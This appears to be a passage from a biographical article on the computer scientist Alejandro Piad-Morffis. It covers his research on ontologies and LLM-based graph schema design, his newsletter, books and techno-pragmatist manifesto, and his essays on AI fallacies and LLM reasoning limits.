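LETO (Learning Engine Through Ontologies), from the same year, was a plan for a whole system. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's page *Alejandro Piad-Morffis*, LETO was meant to discover knowledge continuously from both databases and ordinary text, and to merge it with what it already had. The groups tested its feasibility on IMDB and Twitter, which suit that aim because IMDB is a tidy database and Twitter is not. Estevez-Velarde is again the first author, and Piad Morffis is fifth of six.

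Alicante's list, *Alejandro Piad-Morffis*, includes a 2021 article on using the structure of news stories to detect fake ones and a 2023 article on building a dataset on news reliability with a "human-in-the-loop" method. The term usually means that people correct a program's suggestions and the program learns from the corrections, as in the groups' active-learning tool for health texts. Reliability is harder to label than a Concept or an Action because a story can be partly reliable, and whoever labels it has to weigh evidence as well as read the sentence.

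### Rules that guide a language model

By 2025 the learned model was an LLM, and the rules played a smaller part. *Systematic Evaluation of Rule-Based Analytics for LLM-Driven Graph Data Modelling* (Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues, 2025), with Piad Morffis as fourth of five authors, describes a system that reads ordinary tables and designs a graph database for them. A graph database stores things as nodes and the links between them as relationships. Its design, or schema, lists the types of node, the relationships, and the properties each should have.

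Simple rules first classify each column as categories, text, numbers or dates, and then select suitable analyses. For a column of customer numbers, these include the range, the average and the number of distinct values. The LLM handles the remaining steps, each with its own prompt. For every table, it names the entities, finds relationships between them and assigns each column to an entity or a relationship. It then compares the tables and merges duplicates, for instance where two tables describe the same customers under different names.

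To test whether the analyses helped, the researchers compared three versions of the prompts. One gave the LLM only sample values from each column, another added the analyses as structured data, and the last gave them in prose. Using Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, on their own hardware, they ran each version ten times on Diginetica, a set of linked tables about online shopping. The table shows the percentage of a reference schema that each version recovered, with the standard deviation.

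| Version of the prompts | Node types | Properties | Relationships | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample values only | 85.70 ± 0.00 | 70.87 ± 1.86 | 68.75 ± 13.98 | 75.11 ± 4.91 |
| Analyses as structured data | 85.70 ± 0.00 | 73.88 ± 3.74 | 63.75 ± 3.75 | 74.44 ± 1.11 |
| Analyses as prose | 82.84 ± 5.72 | 74.26 ± 5.68 | 75.00 ± 11.18 | 77.39 ± 7.24 |

Yáñez-Romero and colleagues recommend prose for the best results and structured data for consistency. The case for prose is weak because its overall lead over no analyses is 2.28 points, much less than the variation between runs. The percentages fit a reference schema with seven node types and eight relationships. If the schema is that size, the 6.25-point gain on relationships is an average of half a relationship per run. The case for structured data is better because its overall scores varied much less, although its property scores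 varied more than those from sample values only.

The scoring was also lenient. It measured only recall, so inventing extra relationships did not lower a version's score, and a relationship counted as correct even if its name or direction was wrong. Another LLM, Grok 4, drafted the reference schema, and a human expert corrected it. This was the only point at which a person judged the design, since the system runs without human involvement. The researchers list the other main limits themselves, which are that they used one dataset, one model and very simple rules. A stronger model might need the analyses less, and they planned to test models of other sizes.

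## The newsletter, the books and the public views on AI

Piad Morffis also explains computing and AI to a general audience. This work includes a podcast, a newsletter, books, tutorials and some science fiction. Many of the titles are jokes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

### From *Mostly Harmless AI* to *The Computist Journal*

Piad promised listeners of his podcast, *Mostly Harmless AI*, conversations about AI "and its relation to humanity", some solo and some with friends. Apple's podcast directory lists two episodes without dates, a welcome and an origin story for AI, so the podcast may have come before or after the newsletter. There is little sign that the podcast lasted, though its name did as the title of a book and of a section of the newsletter.

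The newsletter is on Substack. Its earliest essay with a known date is "Can Machines Think?", from 10 July 2023, about Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence. The directory Reletter gives an undated count of 103 issues under the title *Mostly Harmless Ideas*.

The newsletter probably changed its title to *The Computist Journal* between late February and September 2025. Spencer (2025), in *The Insurmountable Problem of Formal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, still used the old title on 25 February, and the newsletter's front page had the new one by September. The best evidence for its title in late 2026 is a directory page from June 2026, Sidestack's *The Transcendent Chronicles*, which also uses the new title and lists more than 5,000 free subscribers.

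Piad Morffis's current posting frequency is unknown. The latest post with a known date, from 20 September 2025, is about building a database for AI programs. In the seven weeks before that, Piad Morffis published at least five posts in the newsletter and two elsewhere. Reletter lists the newsletter as daily, which is far more frequent than these posts indicate. The most popular post on the front page, a list of beautiful algorithms, had 89 likes.

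Piad Morffis's main stated reason for writing is to democratize knowledge, and another aim is to build a community of technology writers on Substack. Charging readers conflicts slightly with the first aim, so Piad Morffis gives some of the work away, such as the first chapter of a book on graphs, and keeps drafts of later chapters for "insiders", presumably paying subscribers.

### Books, tutorials and fiction

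| Project | Subject | Last known activity |
|---|---|---|
| *Mostly Harmless AI* (book) | AI for general readers | Rewritten first chapter, 10 August 2025 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Graphs* (book, with a co-author) | Networks of points and links | Unfinished in Reletter's undated listing |
| *How to Train your Chatbot* (tutorials) | Programs built on LLMs | May 2024 |
| Algorithms series for *The Palindrome* | How to compare the speed of algorithms | 9 September 2025 |
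| *The Transcendent Chronicles* (fiction) | A science fiction universe | 12 September 2024 |

Neither book is known to be finished. *Mostly Harmless AI* was the further along of the two in August 2025. That month, Piad Morffis posted its tenth chapter, on AI for creative professionals, and three days later he posted a heavily updated history of AI as the new first chapter.

The chatbot tutorials are the most practical of these projects. The second lesson shows how to build a program that answers questions about a PDF. A post two weeks later shows how to combine an LLM with Google Search to imitate Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose. That post uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant text and gives it to the LLM along with the question, so the LLM can use facts that were not in its training data.

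In the fiction newsletter *The Transcendent Chronicles*, Piad Morffis published stories alongside invented reference material, including encyclopedia entries and a scale for rating how habitable planets are. The newsletter's dated entries run from October 2023 to September 2024. Reletter lists it as active and twice weekly, but also counts only 12 issues and dates the last one to about two years before May 2026, so it has most likely stopped.

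### Techno-pragmatism

Piad Morffis published *The Techno-Pragmatist Manifesto* on 28 December 2023, about ten weeks after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Piad Morffis's text doesn't name Andreessen, but its title and its subtitle, which calls it a response to techno-pessimists and techno-optimists, suggest that Andreessen's manifesto prompted it. Dave Karpf, another Substack writer, used a similar label, calling himself a "tech pragmatist" while criticising a defence of Andreessen.

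In the manifesto, Piad Morffis rejects both the pessimists' conclusion that collapse is unavoidable and the optimists' conclusion that free markets will work everything out, because people can still choose how to use technology. He starts from facts that both camps cite. Technology has freed much of the world from hunger, illiteracy and many diseases, but the benefits have not reached everyone. People have also strained the planet's resources, and technology now threatens the institutions that helped to improve their lives.

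Most of the principles come with a qualification. Information should be as accessible as possible, though some secrets are justified. Markets encourage innovation within reasonable limits, but some problems are too important to leave to them. Public institutions should set strategy under the scrutiny of independent evaluators.

The commitments are more specific:

- Researchers should follow the evidence even when it contradicts them, disclose conflicts of interest, and let qualified peers try to replicate or refute their work.
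- Educators should spread knowledge as widely as they can afford to. If they have to charge for it, they should try to give less privileged people a fair chance of access.
- Policymakers should use the best available information, ask experts about what they do not know, and cooperate even with their furthest political opponents.
- Technologists should weigh risks and benefits before promoting a technology for wide use, whatever their own stake in it.
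- Citizens should learn about the benefits and harms of technology, then use their votes and purchases to influence it.

Few people would object to most of this manifesto, which is a weakness. It also describes pessimists and optimists in ways that few of them would recognise. People who campaign against a technology usually think they can change the outcome, and an optimist can expect progress without thinking it inevitable. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely each outcome is and what to do before anyone knows which will happen.

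The manifesto is less clear about who bears the burden of proof. Piad Morffis would discourage or ban some uses of technology "provided sufficient evidence of their harmful effects", which puts the burden on those who want restrictions. But he also says technologists must assess the risks before they promote something, which puts at least some of the burden on them. The manifesto doesn't settle who decides while the evidence is still poor. Waiting is reasonable if a harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it, but it is a bad policy if the harm is sudden and irreversible.

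Piad Morffis seems to have published nothing on whether AI could cause human extinction. None of the essay titles on the newsletter's front page in September 2025 was about the subject, although the page showed only a selection. The closest was "The Era of AI is Here", from August 2025, but its subtitle is about a different worry, that AI is coming to mediate all human interactions. The manifesto doesn't imply a view on extinction either, because someone can deny that doom is predetermined and still put its probability at 1% or 50%.

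### The four fallacies

In September 2025 Piad Morffis published "The Four Fallacies of Modern AI", subtitled "And Why Believing in Them Hinders Progress". It discusses a 2021 paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which argued that four common assumptions make AI researchers overconfident. Piad Morffis considers counterarguments to Mitchell and proposes combining cognitive science, the study of how minds work, with scaling, the training of larger networks on more data with more computing power.

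Mitchell's first target is the assumption that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, lies on a continuum with general intelligence. If it doesn't, a program that wins at chess may be no closer to understanding a conversation. This objection was stronger when each program did one thing. A single LLM can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, so some narrow skills do seem to come from more general ones. But Mitchell's question of how to measure progress towards general intelligence remains open. Two months before the fallacies essay, Piad Morffis had suggested avoiding it, in "Forget AGI, Let's Aim for General-Purpose AI Instead". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

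Another assumption is that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Mitchell (2022) illustrated the mistake in a lecture with the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that computers can more easily match adults at checkers than one-year-olds at perception and movement. Mitchell added that common sense is also hard for machines.

Recent results support part of this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, so AI no longer generally fails at simple questions. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These models come from the same generation that is solving open problems in mathematics, so Moravec's contrast still holds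 for perception, though the gap is much smaller. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail at everyday questions.

Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understood anything. In slides for another lecture, Mitchell counts "deep learning" and "neural networks" among the modern examples.

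In an example from Piad Morffis's own research, the designers of the Semantic Neural Network labelled a group of neurons "director" but did not test whether the group still represented directors at the end of training. The usual defence of such names is that researchers can define a word like "understand" by a test and then run the test, but this defence fails when readers forget the definition, as they often do.

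The remaining assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so enough computing power could reproduce it without a body. One of Mitchell's examples is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that $10^{15}$ calculations per second are probably enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. This is not a very good example, because Carlsmith adds that the right software may be very hard to create. LLMs are better evidence on the question, since they have learned a great deal about the world without bodies, though mostly from text written by people with bodies.

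The case for a synthesis depends on whether scaling alone will fix the remaining weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text, so more reasoning probably won't fix them. More visual training data might, in which case scaling would again be enough. If it doesn't, research on how infants learn to see would be an obvious place to look for ideas.

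### Whether language models can reason

Piad Morffis's main essay on this question is "Why Large Language Models Cannot (Still) Actually Reason". According to an undated summary on daily.dev, the essay argues that LLMs imitate reasoning well but often fail at tasks that need deep logical deduction, because they have a fixed computational capacity and choose words partly at random. Spencer's February 2025 piece has a similar thesis, that LLMs "cannot truly reason". Its description mentions *Mostly Harmless Ideas*, so Piad Morffis may have contributed to it.

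The argument from capacity comes from the theory of computation, which Piad Morffis also teaches in the newsletter. An LLM does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, the word or part of a word that it produces next, and it can take only a limited length of text into account. If its vocabulary has $V$ tokens and it can read $L$ of them at once, the number of full-length texts it can distinguish is at most

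$$V^L$$

With 100,000 for both, this is $10^{500{,}000}$, which is finite. In this sense an LLM is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, has unlimited memory. The difference matters for problems of unlimited size, such as checking whether brackets match in texts of every possible length. No finite automaton can do this, because deep enough nesting requires more states than it has.

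A laptop also has finite memory and is a finite automaton in the same sense, so this argument would wrongly imply that laptops cannot run algorithms. Piad Morffis could answer that a laptop program works on larger problems if someone adds memory, while an LLM's limits are built in. But an LLM can also write notes to a file and read them back, so a system built around it can have as much memory as its owner will pay for.

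In the strongest published reply, *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) dispute the idea that LLMs lack the machinery of a general computer. They are answering a general criticism of LLMs, not Piad Morffis in particular. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, is a programmable computer. Their argument is about associative memory, which retrieves stored content from a cue. A Turing machine's program is a table that gives the next action for each combination of state and symbol, so a system that can look up the right entry and write down the result can carry out the program step by step.

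Mathematical work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which an LLM writes out intermediate steps before it answers, supports the same conclusion. The steps serve as working memory, and theorists have proved that they increase what a transformer can compute. According to daily.dev, Piad Morffis considers the technique promising but insufficient. The proofs are consistent with that view because they show what some transformer could compute, and training may never produce that transformer.

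Randomness is a more practical worry. If an LLM gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 100-step deduction correctly only about 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Computer scientists routinely use random algorithms, though, and reduce errors through repetition. With ten independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. The difficulty is finding a reliable check. Piad Morffis considers self-critique, in which an LLM reviews its own answer, insufficient. This is reasonable, because an LLM that misinterprets a problem may well misinterpret it again when checking. A separate program that verifies each logical step avoids this problem. Piad Morffis accepts that such external tools help, but argues that the LLM's randomness remains.

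The evidence in early 2025 was mixed. In January, Quanta Magazine reported that LLMs struggled with tasks that combine many steps, such as a logic puzzle with 15 clues about five houses and their occupants, and that the results suggested a hard limit. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited experiments as evidence that LLMs had learned general algorithms and used internal representations of the world, which would mean that memorised patterns could not explain everything they did.

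By late 2026 the claim that LLMs cannot manage deep deduction was wrong. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Retraction Watch's October article, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December article from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The checkers only verify arguments, so the model deserves the credit for finding the counterexample.

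A narrower version of Piad Morffis's argument has held up better. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its manuscripts because of a sign error, and Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models still answer some easy questions inconsistently. People who need a guarantee that a particular deduction is right still have to check it or have a program check it.
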